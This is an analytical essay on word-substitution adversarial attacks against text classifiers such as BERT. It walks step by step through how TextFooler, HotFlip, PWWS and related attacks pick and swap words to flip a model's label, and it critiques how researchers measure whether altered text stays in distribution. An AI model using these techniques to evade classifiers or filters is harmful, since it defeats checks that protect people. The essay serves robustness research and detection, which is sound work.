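# Measuring whether adversarial text stays in distribution

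## What the checks measure and which distribution they refer to

In research on language models, an adversarial example is a text that someone has altered so that a model misclassifies it after classifying the original correctly. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) opens with an example based on a line from a film review: "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd." A version of BERT, a 2018 language model that researchers adapt to particular tasks by further training, correctly labelled the line negative. Changing "film" to "films" made the model label it positive, though the added letter is very unlikely to change a reader's view of the review.

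The victim model is the model that the altered text is meant to mislead. Researchers usually start with the attack success rate, the share of attempted texts for which an attack changes the victim model's correct answer to a wrong one. Many papers instead report the accuracy that remains after the attack, which is easy to confuse with the success rate. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) attacked a BERT classifier of news articles and reduced its accuracy from 94.2% to 12.5%, a success rate of about 87%. In *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020) ran the same attack against BERT on the same news collection and reported a success rate of 56.1%. Each team drew its own sample of 1,000 test texts, and the two may have set different limits on what the attack could change. A success rate means little without a description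 of the altered texts, which researchers use the other checks to provide.

### How a substitution attack works

A substitution attack is a program that replaces words one after another until the victim model's answer changes. *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2021) divides this into finding candidate replacements for each word and then searching through the combinations. With fifty candidates for each of twenty words, there are more than 10^34 possible texts, which is too many to search in full, so the programs take shortcuts.

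TextFooler, Jin and colleagues' attack, is a good example to follow step by step. It uses only the victim model's output probabilities and needs no access to its internals.

1. The program deletes each word in turn and records how far the probability of the correct label falls: importance of a word = P(correct label, whole text) − P(correct label, text without the word). If the deletion alone changes the label, the program adds the amount by which the new label's probability rose. It sorts the words by this score and drops function words such as "the" and "when".
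2. For the top word, it looks up the fifty nearest words in a set of word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place words of similar meaning close together. It throws out candidates with a different part of speech, and candidates that would make the whole sentence too dissimilar from the original.
3. It tries the survivors on the victim model. If any of them flips the label, the program keeps the one that leaves the sentence closest to the original and stops. If none does, it keeps the one that lowers the correct label's probability most and moves on to the next word.

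On film-review sentences averaging twenty words, this took 166 queries to BERT per text and changed 16.7% of the words.

Much of the attack's effect comes from ranking words by influence. When Jin and colleagues had the program pick words at random instead and held everything else fixed, BERT's accuracy on the film reviews after the attack was 68.3%, against 11.5% with the ranking. The ranking also affects later checks of salience, meaning how strongly a word influences the victim model's output as estimated by an attribution method. Because the attack deliberately chose influential words, a finding that the changed words were influential partly reflects the attack's first step. The stopping rule has a similar effect on confidence, the highest probability that the victim model assigns to any class. A program that stops as soon as the predicted label changes will tend to leave texts just across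 the boundary between two labels, where confidence is often low anyway.

Attacks differ most visibly in where the replacements come from:

- HotFlip, by Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, swaps single characters. It uses the victim model's gradients (the slopes that tell how the error would change with each edit) and allows a swap only if the result is not a word in the vocabulary.
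- PWWS, by Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, takes synonyms from WordNet, a large lexical database of English, and swaps names for other names of the same type.
- TextFooler takes neighbours from word embeddings tuned for finding synonyms.
- BERT-Attack, by Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, takes BERT's top predictions for a position while the original word stays in view.
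- *BAE* (2020), by Garg and Ramakrishnan, hides a word or opens a gap beside it and has BERT fill the blank, as Liu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack*, and the CLARE paper describe it.
- CLARE, by Li, Zhang and colleagues, fills blanks with RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. It can replace a word, insert one or merge two into one, at any position.

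BERT-Attack, BAE and CLARE fill in words with a masked language model, a network trained to guess a hidden word from the words around it. Such a model is good at producing words that fit, but they may not keep the original meaning. BERT-Attack gives the example of "I like the cat", where "dog" is just as fluent if "cat" is hidden. It therefore leaves the original word visible. For sentiment tasks, it also uses a dictionary to remove antonyms, because BERT's predictions do not separate them from synonyms.

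All six attacks date from 2017 to 2020 and targeted small classifiers (the BERT that TextFooler attacked has 110 million parameters). *Breaking BERT* (2025), which attacks a BERT classifier of Twitter posts, still reviews two of them, BAE and BERT-Attack, and *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) still presents another, CLARE, as a way to get fluent output. The figures are evidence about small classifiers, and experiments on the large models of 2026 would be needed to show how far they apply to those models.

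### Why researchers fall back on proxies

An attacker can change every pixel in an image by an amount too small to see, and capping the size of the change reasonably guarantees that the picture looks the same. In text, even the smallest possible edit, a single character, is visible. Morris and colleagues conclude that two different texts are never entirely indistinguishable, so text needs a different definition from the one used for images.

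Ren and colleagues try to apply the image definition to text by requiring the numerical distance between the original and the altered text to stay under a limit. For words, the usable version of such a distance is little more than a count of how many changed. They also add requirements that matter more: no common misspellings, correct grammar, and no significant shift in meaning. A count alone is not enough because, as Ebrahimi and colleagues observe, changing "good" to "bad" in "this was a good movie" alters only one word, and the model *should* change its answer.

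Researchers want to know whether human readers still give the altered text the original's correct label (its validity) and whether they would suspect that a computer had tampered with it. Only people can settle these questions, but human studies are slow and expensive, so most papers report several proxy measures alongside a small human study.

| Proxy | What it records | Yardstick | What it can miss |
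|---|---|---|---|
| Share of words changed | Changed words as a percentage of the text | The original text | One word can reverse the meaning |
| Unseen tokens | Words or word pieces that never occur in the victim model's task training set | That training set | Readers may correct a misspelling without effort |
| Word frequency | How common the new words are | Whichever collection the researcher counts | A common word in the wrong place |
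| Salience | Influence of the changed words on the output | The victim model | Many attacks pick influential words by design |
| Confidence drop | Confidence on the original minus confidence on the altered text | The victim model | A wrong answer can come with *more* confidence |
| Perplexity | How improbable a language model finds the text | The text that the language model learned from | A fluent sentence with a new meaning |
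| Grammar errors | Errors that a checker finds beyond those in the original | The checker's rules | Correct but peculiar wording |
| Embedding similarity | Closeness of two texts once a network has turned them into lists of numbers | The original text | Changes of meaning in short sentences |
| Human judgement | Readers' labels, ratings or suspicions | The readers' own expectations | Whatever the question did not ask |

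In a typical comparison, from the CLARE experiments on news articles, TextFooler changed 23.3% of the words and added 1.43 grammar errors per text. CLARE changed 6.1% and added 0.17, and it also succeeded more often. The ranking of these two attacks is probably right, since CLARE did better on every measure reported.

The columns are less independent than they look. Jin and colleagues regressed embedding similarity on the share of words changed and got r-squared values of 0.94 for classification tasks and 0.97 for tasks that involve judging whether one sentence follows from another, so the two columns together provide little more evidence than one. TextFooler and CLARE both discard candidates that score too low on a network called the Universal Sentence Encoder, and their papers then report similarity measured by the same encoder, so a decent average partly reflects that filter. Li and colleagues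 also average every measure except the success rate over successful attacks only, so an attack that succeeds only on easy texts has its quality measured only on those texts.

### Three reference distributions

Several of these proxies are supposed to show whether a text is in distribution, meaning that it resembles the texts in some reference collection. The term means nothing until someone names the collection. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual formal account, in which training texts and ordinary test texts come from one source distribution, out-of-distribution texts come from another, and adversarial texts belong to a shifted distribution *around* the original one. This account describes whole collections, but the checks apply it to single texts or even single words, where the choice of collection can determine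 the result.

Papers tend to conflate three distributions. The first is the victim model's task training set, which can be small. The film review set that Jin and colleagues used has about 9,000 sentences. The second is general written language, which researchers approximate with a large language model's training text. The third is what a reader expects to find in the particular place where the text appears, which no dataset contains.

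An example from Morris and colleagues shows how these distributions differ. They change the opening of Shakespeare's Sonnet 18 to "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?", which keeps the meaning and, in their judgment, is still grammatical. In present-day English, "gonna" is common and "thee" is rare. But a reader of the sonnet expects "thee" and may well suspect that "gonna" was inserted, since Shakespeare never used the word and its first recorded use dates from 1806. "Gonna" would be an unseen token for a classifier trained only on Elizabethan verse, but almost certainly not for one trained on social media posts. A reader's expectations also depend on the setting, so a sentence that passes in a kindergartner's homework could look suspicious in an academic paper.

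Words that are missing from the task training set affect some victim models more than others. An older word-level classifier maps every word outside its vocabulary to the same symbol, which discards the word's meaning. BERT splits a rare word into smaller pieces that are in its vocabulary. It was also pretrained on a large amount of general text, so it may have learned a word well even if that word never appears in a task training set of 9,000 film reviews. The same share of unseen tokens could therefore do serious harm to the older model's performance and almost none to BERT's.

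So an attack can also meet one standard by construction without being checked against another. BERT-Attack, BAE and CLARE choose words that fit the context in general written language, but they do not check whether the task's training set contains the chosen word or whether a reader would expect it there.

### Three uses for the same numbers

People run these checks to judge how good an attack is, to detect attacks, or to explain why the model failed. The same result can be desirable for one purpose and undesirable for another.

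One of the HotFlip examples changes "mood" to "mooP" in a news item about the hundredth birthday of the South African township of Soweto. The classifier had filed the original under World with 57% confidence, but it filed the altered version under Sci/Tech with 95% confidence. The new string is outside the vocabulary by the attack's own rule, but readers cope well with such edits. When Ebrahimi and colleagues tested crowd workers, median labelling accuracy was 87.49% on clean texts and 85.71% on altered ones. The odd string helps a defender, because a spell check in front of the classifier can remove common misspellings, as Ren and colleagues note. It also offers a clue to why the classifier failed. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that changing one character often moves the model's internal representation of a word towards unrelated words. After "past" became "pas!t", for example, its nearest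 neighbours included "pasture" and "pastor".

The confidence drop in the Soweto item is 57 minus 95, or −38 percentage points, which means confidence rose. A detector that flags unsure predictions would miss this item. The HotFlip experiments count an attack as successful only when confidence in the wrong answer reaches a set level. Single-word swaps by PWWS can lower or raise confidence. Replacing "publishing" with "publication" took a news classifier from 91.26% confidence in the right answer to 33.81% in a wrong one, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four classes. Replacing "nuclear" with "atomic" raised confidence from 74.25% to 86.66%.

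Some definitions combine these purposes in one term. *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2021) defines an attack's imperceptibility as how likely its outputs are to escape detectors or humans. "MooP" shows how easily text can escape one but not the other, at least when a reader's only task is to label it. The same paper reports a greedy search on four film reviews. As the search pushed BERT further from the correct answer, the number of replaced words rose quickly and the similarity to the original fell. An attacker who wants the model to make a confident mistake therefore tends to produce lower-quality text.

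Explaining why attacks succeed requires the most data. Finding an unseen token in most successful attacks on a model would suggest a cause only if such tokens were clearly rarer in failed attacks and in unaltered texts that the model classifies correctly. A detector that counts unseen tokens also needs the comparison with unaltered texts, because it gives the false positive rate, the share of unaltered texts that the detector wrongly flags.

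## Unseen words, salient words and lost confidence in a relation-extraction study

In *Normal vs. Adversarial*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2021) tried to explain why some attacks succeed against classifiers that identify the relation between two named things in a sentence. They concluded that the words an attack inserts are either missing from the classifier's training set or superficially associated with one of its labels, and that salient words are directly correlated with the changes an attack makes. They measured unseen tokens, salience and confidence on the same altered texts, so their study is useful for seeing what each measure counts. I think the evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest, mainly because there is little to compare them with.

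### The task, the classifiers and the attacks

A relation classifier receives a sentence with two marked names and picks the relation between them from a fixed list. For "Obama was born in Honolulu", the correct label is "place_of_birth". Li and colleagues used two collections of such sentences:

- Wiki80 has 80 relations with 700 sentences each, or 56,000 in all. According to OpenNRE's *Settings and Benchmark*, part of the documentation for a relation-extraction toolkit, it derives from a larger collection called FewRel. Han, Zhu and colleagues, in *FewRel*, took their sentences from Wikipedia and had crowd workers filter the labels.
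- TACRED has 106,264 sentences and 42 labels, one of which means that none of the listed relations holds. By OpenNRE's count, only 21,784 sentences express a relation, which is about a fifth.

An attack on most TACRED sentences therefore has to make the classifier predict a relation that is not there, while an attack on Wiki80 has to make it predict one relation in place of another.

Both victim models are versions of BERT that receive markers around the two names. In the model that the study calls BERT, the final layer uses the numbers that the network computes for a marker at the start of the text. In the other, MTB (short for "Matching the Blanks", a training method), the final layer uses the numbers computed at the two names.

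The researchers ran HotFlip, PWWS and TextFooler against both models on both collections, twelve combinations in all. They barred the attacks from changing the names, which is sensible because replacing "Honolulu" would change the fact that the classifier has to identify. But this also prevents the attacks from changing some of the most influential words. A year earlier, Li, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *On Robustness and Bias Analysis of BERT-based Relation Extraction*, had tested BERT on Wiki80 with parts of the input missing. BERT scored 86.2 on full sentences, 66.5 with only the two names, and 52.4 on sentences with the names hidden.

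The GitHub account zxlzr published the study's code as *DiagnoseAdv*, along with a sample altered text. In the original, Tom Thabane resigned "to form the All Basotho Convention", and the correct label is "org:founded_by". In the altered version he resigned "to shape" it, and the classifier labels him a top member or employee with 46.6% confidence. The original label is arguably no longer correct, because someone who resigns to shape a party need not have founded it. The attack counts as a success even though its validity is doubtful, and none of the study's three measures would reveal the problem.

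The 2020 study also shows how much the attacks hurt BERT on test sentences, and includes several changes that involve no attack. The scores below are F1, which combines the share of reported relations that are correct with the share of true relations the classifier finds. On Wiki80, where every sentence has exactly one of the 80 relations, F1 equals accuracy.

| Test sentences | BERT on Wiki80 | BERT on TACRED |
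|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.2 | 67.5 |
| Words between the names replaced with similar words | 81.6 | 60.4 |
| Frequent words replaced with rarer ones | 80.2 | 64.7 |
| Names replaced with other names of the same type | 78.4 | 57.8 |
| Altered by HotFlip | 56.3 | 49.2 |
| Altered by PWWS | 52.9 | 37.7 |

If each attacked set contains one version of every test sentence, PWWS succeeded on about 39% of the Wiki80 sentences that BERT had classified correctly, and HotFlip on about 35%. These rates may be a little high for the 2021 setting, because PWWS as described in 2020 also replaces names.

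The second row is the most useful comparison. For these sentences, Li and colleagues chose replacements from WordNet, lists of common alternatives and RoBERTa's predictions, without looking for ones that would fool BERT. They checked 200 of the sentences with replaced words or names by hand and found only two with a wrong label. Replacing words this way lowered BERT's score on Wiki80 by 4.6 points, while PWWS lowered it by 33.3. The two methods may have replaced different numbers of words, so the comparison isn't fully controlled, but it suggests that most of the drop comes from searching for replacements that fool the model, and much less of it from unfamiliar wording alone.

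### How integrated gradients scores a word

To measure salience, the researchers used integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced for dividing a network's output among the parts of its input. Let F be the network's output for a label, x the input as a list of numbers, and x′ a baseline input. The score of the i-th number is:

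IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i] dα

The calculation goes as follows.

1. Choose a baseline that represents the absence of information. For images this can be a black picture. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest word embeddings made up entirely of zeros.
2. Move from the baseline to the real input in a straight line. At α = 0 the network receives the baseline, at α = 1 it receives the real text, and at α = 0.5 every number is halfway between the two.
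3. At each point on the line, compute the gradient, which is how quickly the output would change with a small change in x_i.
4. Average the gradients and multiply by the distance that x_i has travelled from its baseline value.

A computer approximates the integral with a finite number of points, usually between 20 and 300.

The averaging matters because the gradient at the real input alone can be misleading. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, which would suggest that the input has no influence, even though the output would be 0 if the input were 0. Integrated gradients averages the slope of 1 over the first half of the path with the slope of 0 over the second half, which gives 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, the amount by which the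 output changed. In general, the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. Confident classifiers are often in such a flat region, so integrated gradients suits them better than a plain gradient does.

Completeness does not determine how to divide the credit among inputs. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is zero for both, and the inputs are 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input. The Shapley-Shubik method from economics, which also has a respectable theory behind it, gives half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the choice between them seems somewhat subjective.

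For text, the researcher must also choose how to combine the scores for each token, because the version of BERT in these studies represents every token with 768 numbers and the formula produces a score for each one. Adding the scores keeps the sign, which shows whether the token supports the label or counts against it, while taking their vector norm discards that information.

zxlzr's repository contains a set of scores for an unaltered sentence about an election in 1995. The highest scores belong to "arrangement" (1.0), "electoral" (0.75) and "alliance" (0.64), and a comma has the lowest, at exactly 0. All the scores together come to about 7.8, which is more than a probability can change. The code has apparently rescaled the scores within each text so that they run from 0 to 1. This keeps the ranking of the tokens, which is all that a top-three measure needs, but a score of 0.2 then means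 only that a token had little influence compared with the strongest token in the same sentence. It can't be compared with a score of 0.2 in another sentence.

Salience methods can score the same token very differently, even for the same model and text. In a film review shown in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021), the token "eastwood" gets the highest score from one common method, the lowest from two others and a middling score from integrated gradients. To test the methods, the researchers planted artificial tokens in training texts and made those tokens determine the label. BERT models trained on these texts reached at least 99.7% accuracy on test sets where only the planted tokens predicted the label, while models trained on the original texts got 50%. The researchers therefore knew which tokens mattered and could check whether each method ranked them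 at the top. Some of the most popular configurations did badly even on simple cases. Details such as the choice of baseline, or whether to combine scores by sum or by vector length, could change the result considerably.

The straight line from the baseline to the text also causes a problem, because words occupy separate points in the embedding space and most of the space between them corresponds to no word. Using the standard method to study unfamiliar words therefore means feeding the network inputs that are stranger than any unfamiliar word. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) proposes a path through or near real words instead, so that the gradients don't come from "out-of-distribution unseen embedding points". *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) takes a similar approach with evenly spaced points. The baseline has the same problem as the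 path. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) lists four candidates for RoBERTa (zeros, the embedding of a hidden word, the embedding of padding, and the average embedding) and warns that only an appropriate choice gives reliable scores.

The salience results in *Normal vs. Adversarial* still have some value, but "one of the three most salient tokens" means one of the top three under one configuration of one method. Another configuration could well give a different three.

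### What the three columns count

The study's results consist mainly of three figures for each combination of attack, model and collection.

| Column | What it counts | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Salient token changed | Share of altered texts in which the attack changed at least one of the three most salient tokens | 63% to 92% |
| Unseen token present | Share of altered texts that contain at least one token missing from the task training set | 49.47% for HotFlip against BERT on Wiki80, the highest of the three attacks there |
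| Change in confidence | Average difference in confidence between original and altered texts | Does not rise and fall with the unseen-token column across attacks |

The first two columns count texts, not words. A text counts once whether the attack changed one salient token or all three, and whether it introduced one unseen token or six. According to zxlzr's description of the data, the attacks usually produced one or two altered versions of each original, so the texts are not fully independent.

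### Unseen tokens per text and per changed word

The share of texts that contain *at least one* unseen token will rise with the number of words an attack changes, even if each replacement is no more likely to be unseen. If every replacement has a 10% chance of being unseen, an attack that changes one word per text will leave an unseen token in 10% of its texts. An attack that changes four words will do so in 34%, and one that changes seven will do so in 52%.

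To compare attacks fairly, one needs the rate per changed token. The study's figures allow a rough estimate. Let s be the share of texts with an unseen token and k the average number of changes per text. If each replacement is unseen with the same probability p, independently of the others, then the chance that a text has none is (1 − p)^k, and so:

p = 1 − (1 − s)^(1/k)

The estimates below follow from this formula. They are not results that Li and colleagues reported.

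| Attack on BERT, Wiki80 | Estimated share of changed tokens that are unseen |
|---|---|
| HotFlip | 9.7% |
| PWWS | 11.3% |
| TextFooler | 13.7% |

Ranking the attacks by estimated rate per change reverses their order. HotFlip has the highest share of texts with an unseen token but the lowest estimated rate per change, because it changed more words, about 6.7 per text. For the figures to be consistent, PWWS must have changed fewer than 5.7 words per text and TextFooler fewer than 4.7. Reading the original column as a ranking of how exotic each attack's vocabulary is would therefore put the attacks in the wrong order.

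The estimates are fragile, however. Unseen tokens probably cluster, since a sentence on a technical subject may attract several at once, and the number of changes varies from text to text. Both make the true rate higher than the formula's estimate, and the second can make it much higher. If HotFlip had changed one word in half of its texts and about twelve in the other half, the same 49.47% would correspond to a rate of about 14% per change, slightly above the estimate for TextFooler. So the calculation shows that the column can't be used to rank the attacks, but it doesn't establish the reverse ranking either. Counting the unseen tokens among all changed tokens would settle the ranking, and would be easy with the released files.

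HotFlip's figure is also odd because fewer than half of the altered texts contain an unseen word. The attack's original rule accepts only swaps that produce a word outside the vocabulary, so nearly all of the texts should contain one. Either this study's version of HotFlip mostly put in real words, or the study counted word pieces, and most pieces of a misspelling will have appeared somewhere in 50,000 sentences. The difference matters because a text full of misspellings could contain no unseen word pieces.

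The larger objection is that BERT may have learned a word well in pretraining even if the task training set lacks it. This is especially likely with Wiki80, since its sentences come from Wikipedia, which was also part of BERT's pretraining text. BERT has not been trained on that word in connection with the relation labels, but this is a much milder kind of unfamiliarity. Separating the two kinds would require dividing the unseen tokens into those that are common in the pretraining text and those that are rare there, then checking whether the classifier fails more often on the rare ones. The column also doesn't distinguish a word that occurs once in the training set from one that occurs ten thousand times.

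Without a comparison group, even a correct count per token would not show that unseen tokens *cause* the errors. The 2020 study's sentences with harmless replacements would make a good comparison group, since BERT still got most of them right. If 10% of those replacements were also unseen, the presence of unseen tokens would explain very little. Sundararajan and colleagues faced a related problem when they considered testing salience scores by altering the most salient pixels of an image and watching the output fall. The output might fall simply because the network had never seen such an image in training.

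Adversarial training, in which researchers add altered texts to the training set, produced a result at least consistent with the unseen-token account. After Li and colleagues trained BERT on PWWS's outputs, its score on the Wiki80 sentences that PWWS had altered rose from 52.9 to 86.4. All or many of the replacement words were no longer unseen, but the classifier could also have learned other regularities in PWWS's outputs. On TACRED, the retrained model scored 72.1 on the attacked sentences and only 65.9 on the originals, which is hard to explain by better vocabulary alone. Attacked sentences should not be easier than real ones, so it looks as though they contain some clue to the right answer, or the test reused texts generated to fool the old model.

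### How often chance would touch a salient word

Between 63% and 92% of the altered texts had a change to at least one of the three most salient tokens. The sentences are short, so an attack that changes several words will fairly often change one of those three by chance. These percentages are therefore not strong evidence that attacks target the words the classifier relies on.

Suppose a sentence has n tokens that the attack may replace, including the three most salient, and the attack changes k of them at random. The chance that it misses all three is C(n − 3, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 20 replaceable tokens and four changes, the chance of missing all three is 2,380 / 4,845, or 49%, so the attack would change at least one of the three in about 51% of sentences. The next table covers other cases.

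| Replaceable tokens | 2 changed | 4 changed | 7 changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 37% | 64% | 88% |
| 20 | 28% | 51% | 75% |
| 30 | 19% | 36% | 56% |

The right baseline therefore depends heavily on the attack and the sentence. A result of 63% would be well above chance for an attack that changes two words out of 20, but below chance for one that changes seven. The highest result, 92%, is above every figure in the table, so salience and the attacks' choices are very probably related in at least some of the combinations, but the column alone is not enough to tell how strongly.

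The ban on changing names lowers the baseline. In the election sentence from zxlzr's repository, "alliance" is one of the top three tokens, but no attack could change it because it is part of a party's name. If only two of the top three are replaceable, four random changes among 20 tokens would alter at least one of them in 37% of texts. This could be common, because BERT relies heavily on names. The observed figures would then be more impressive than the 51% baseline suggests, assuming that the study's ranking included names.

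A gap above chance would still be unsurprising, since these attacks are designed to find influential words. HotFlip picks its targets using gradients, which integrated gradients also uses. A high figure mainly confirms that integrated gradients broadly agrees with the attacks' own rankings. This is a useful check on the salience method but provides little evidence about adversarial texts in particular. A more informative test would use an attack that picks positions at random and compare its successes with its failures.

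Li and colleagues also found that most of the changed tokens had low salience. This is consistent with the column, which counts a text if at least one of its changes falls on a top-three token. By the estimate above, HotFlip made about 6.7 changes per text against BERT on Wiki80. At most three of those can fall on the top three tokens, so at least 55% of its changes must have fallen elsewhere.

Some of the low-salience changes may be unnecessary, since these attacks keep earlier replacements even when a later one has most of the effect. Others may matter only in combination, as in the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, where integrated gradients assigns an input no credit although the output depends on it. One could distinguish these cases by restoring the original words one at a time and checking whether the classifier still makes the mistake.

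### Confidence and unseen words

The third column gives the average change in confidence between the original and the altered text. Evidence that unseen tokens lower the classifier's confidence would support the study's account. To show this, one would compare the fall in confidence for altered texts that contain an unseen token with the fall for those that don't. The published tables give only one average for each combination, which mixes both groups.

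Attacks that leave more unseen tokens do not consistently lower confidence more. This is weak evidence against a link, because there are only three attacks per model and collection, and they differ in many other ways, including how many words they change. Averages over whole attacks could easily hide a relationship among individual texts or create a false one.

A comparison of texts with and without unseen tokens would have to hold the number of changes and the classifier's original confidence roughly constant. Texts that required many changes are more likely to contain an unseen token. They are also likely to be the ones on which the classifier was hardest to fool, perhaps because it was very confident to begin with. A larger fall in confidence among texts with unseen tokens might then reflect only their higher original confidence.

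The measured loss of confidence also depends on which label's probability is subtracted. The repository stores the confidence of whatever label the classifier predicts, so for the Thabane sentence it stores 46.6% for the *wrong* label. The probability of the correct label must be lower, and could be close to zero. Two altered texts may therefore have the same stored confidence even if the classifier assigns the correct label nearly as much probability in one and almost none in the other. With 42 possible labels, 46.6% is also far above the roughly 2.4% expected from a random guess. Modest confidence after these attacks is partly due to their stopping at the first change of label.

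### Most of the attacked texts were probably training texts

The study counts 55,193 of Wiki80's 56,000 sentences (98.6%) as correctly classified, but BERT's accuracy on the Wiki80 test sentences was only 86.2%. Both figures can be right only if the first includes sentences that BERT had trained on.

The sizes fit this closely. The 2020 study had 5,600 test sentences for Wiki80, which leaves 50,400 for training. At 86.2% accuracy, BERT would get about 4,827 of the test sentences right. The other 50,366 of the 55,193 correct answers would have to come from the training sentences, which means 99.9% accuracy on them. That is normal for a model of this size on its own training data. Even if BERT had classified every test sentence correctly, about 90% of the 55,193 would still have to be training sentences.

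zxlzr's repository points the same way. The instructions tell users to select the correctly classified sentences first and then attack them, and the listed files include altered texts and salience scores for the training portions of both collections, next to those for the held-out portions. It remains possible that the published averages draw on a smaller selection, but the count of 55,193 makes it likely that training sentences dominate the Wiki80 results.

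This affects the unseen-token column because every token in a training sentence is, by definition, in the training set. The share for unaltered texts is therefore exactly zero, and any unseen token in the altered version must come from the attack. With new sentences, some originals would contain unseen words, such as unusual names, and BERT would still classify many of them correctly. A detector that flags unseen tokens would have a false positive rate of zero on the training sentences, but an unknown, possibly high, rate in actual use.

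The confidence column has a similar problem. A classifier that gets 99.9% of its training sentences right will usually be extremely confident about them, partly because it has fitted those exact sentences. Its confidence therefore starts unusually high and is likely to fall further after an attack than it would on new text. Some of the fall may have nothing to do with the attack's choice of words, because almost any edit turns a sentence the model has memorised into one it hasn't. Repeating the counts on the held-out sentences alone would fix both problems, and it would take little work because the repository already lists the files needed.

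### Words that point to a label

The study's other explanation, besides unseen tokens, is that an attack can exploit superficial cues, which are words the classifier has learned to connect with a label regardless of the sentence's meaning. In 2020, Li and colleagues gave the example of "airport", which is frequent in sentences about which place a transport hub serves. A classifier may therefore choose that relation whenever it sees the word and do worse on "train station". For the 2021 study, the researchers checked 3,868 altered samples by hand and linked 58.12% of them, about 2,250, to such associations. Their example is "birth", which a classifier can easily learn to treat as a sign of a birth-related label.

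This mechanism is plausible and would explain why ordinary words can fool the classifier. Other models have the same weakness. Bastings and colleagues cite earlier work in which BERT classifiers of film reviews learned to rely on phrases such as "3 out of 10" and largely ignore the rest of the review.

The 58.12% figure has no baseline, because the researchers did not apply the same check to unaltered sentences that BERT classified correctly or to altered ones that failed to fool it. A person who already knows which label the classifier chose can often find a word in the sentence that fits it. If the same person could do this for half of the unaltered sentences, the result for the altered ones would be unremarkable. Ideally, the checkers would not know which sentences an attack had changed or whether it had succeeded.

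"Birth" is good evidence for a birth-related label, and a careful human reader would use it too. It becomes a superficial shortcut only if the classifier follows it when the rest of the sentence supports a different label. One could test this by inserting "birth" into sentences that express other relations and counting how often the classifier switches to a birth-related label, with a neutral word of similar frequency as the control. Bastings and colleagues' use of planted tokens shows that this kind of experiment is practical.

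The 2020 study comes closest to such a test. Replacing frequent words with rarer ones throughout the test sentences lowered BERT's score by 6.0 points on Wiki80 and 2.8 on TACRED. BERT therefore depends somewhat on frequent cue words, but these losses are much smaller than the 33.3 and 29.8 points that PWWS caused. Part of the difference must come from the search, since an attack keeps trying replacements until the prediction changes. The rest could come from cues that are not especially frequent, from unseen words, or from replacements like "shape" for "form" that change the sentence's meaning. All of these results come from BERT classifiers from 2020 and 2021, and it seems that no one has published the same counts for a current large model.

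## How rare the substituted words and phrases are

A count of unseen tokens treats every word that occurs in the training set alike, however rare it is. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, instead compared how often replaced words and their replacements occur in the victim model's training set. They found that the replacements are much rarer and built a detector that uses this gap. In their data, however, substituting random synonyms produces an even wider gap. A drop in word frequency is therefore mostly a sign of synonym substitution in general, and it explains little about why the model gets the wrong answer.

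### Word frequencies before and after a swap

Mozes and colleagues used two collections of film reviews with positive and negative labels: IMDb, which has full-length reviews, and SST-2, which has much shorter passages. Their main victim model was a version of RoBERTa with 125 million parameters. It classified 93.4% of the IMDb test reviews and 94.9% of the SST-2 test passages correctly. They replaced words in four ways:

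- RANDOM picks words at random and replaces each with a random synonym from WordNet.
- PRIORITIZED also starts from random words, but it tries the synonyms on the victim model and keeps the one that changes the correct label's probability most.
- GENETIC maintains a population of altered texts and improves it over several generations.
- PWWS uses the victim model's output to choose both the word and its WordNet synonym.

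Each word's score is the natural logarithm of its count in the training set. A word that occurs 1,000 times scores 6.9, and one that occurs 100 times scores 4.6. Counts grow with the size of the training set, so scores can be compared within IMDb or within SST-2, but not between the two.

| Collection | Method | Replaced words | All replacements | d | Replacements seen in training | d | RoBERTa's accuracy afterwards |
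|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | RANDOM | 7.6 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 4.4 | 1.3 | 87.3% |
| IMDb | PRIORITIZED | 7.6 | 3.6 | 1.5 | 4.4 | 1.3 | 41.5% |
| IMDb | GENETIC | 6.5 | 3.7 | 1.3 | 4.0 | 1.2 | 47.7% |
| IMDb | PWWS | 6.9 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 41.0% |
| SST-2 | RANDOM | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 4.0 | 0.6 | 87.2% |
| SST-2 | PRIORITIZED | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 4.0 | 0.6 | 68.9% |
| SST-2 | GENETIC | 4.4 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 40.8% |
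| SST-2 | PWWS | 4.8 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 4.0 | 0.4 | 57.4% |

The scores are logarithms of word counts, so a difference between two scores corresponds to a ratio between two counts. PWWS lowered the average score on IMDb from 6.9 to 4.4. A typical replaced word occurred about 990 times in the training set and a typical replacement about 80 times, which makes the replacement about 12 times rarer (e^2.5 ≈ 12).

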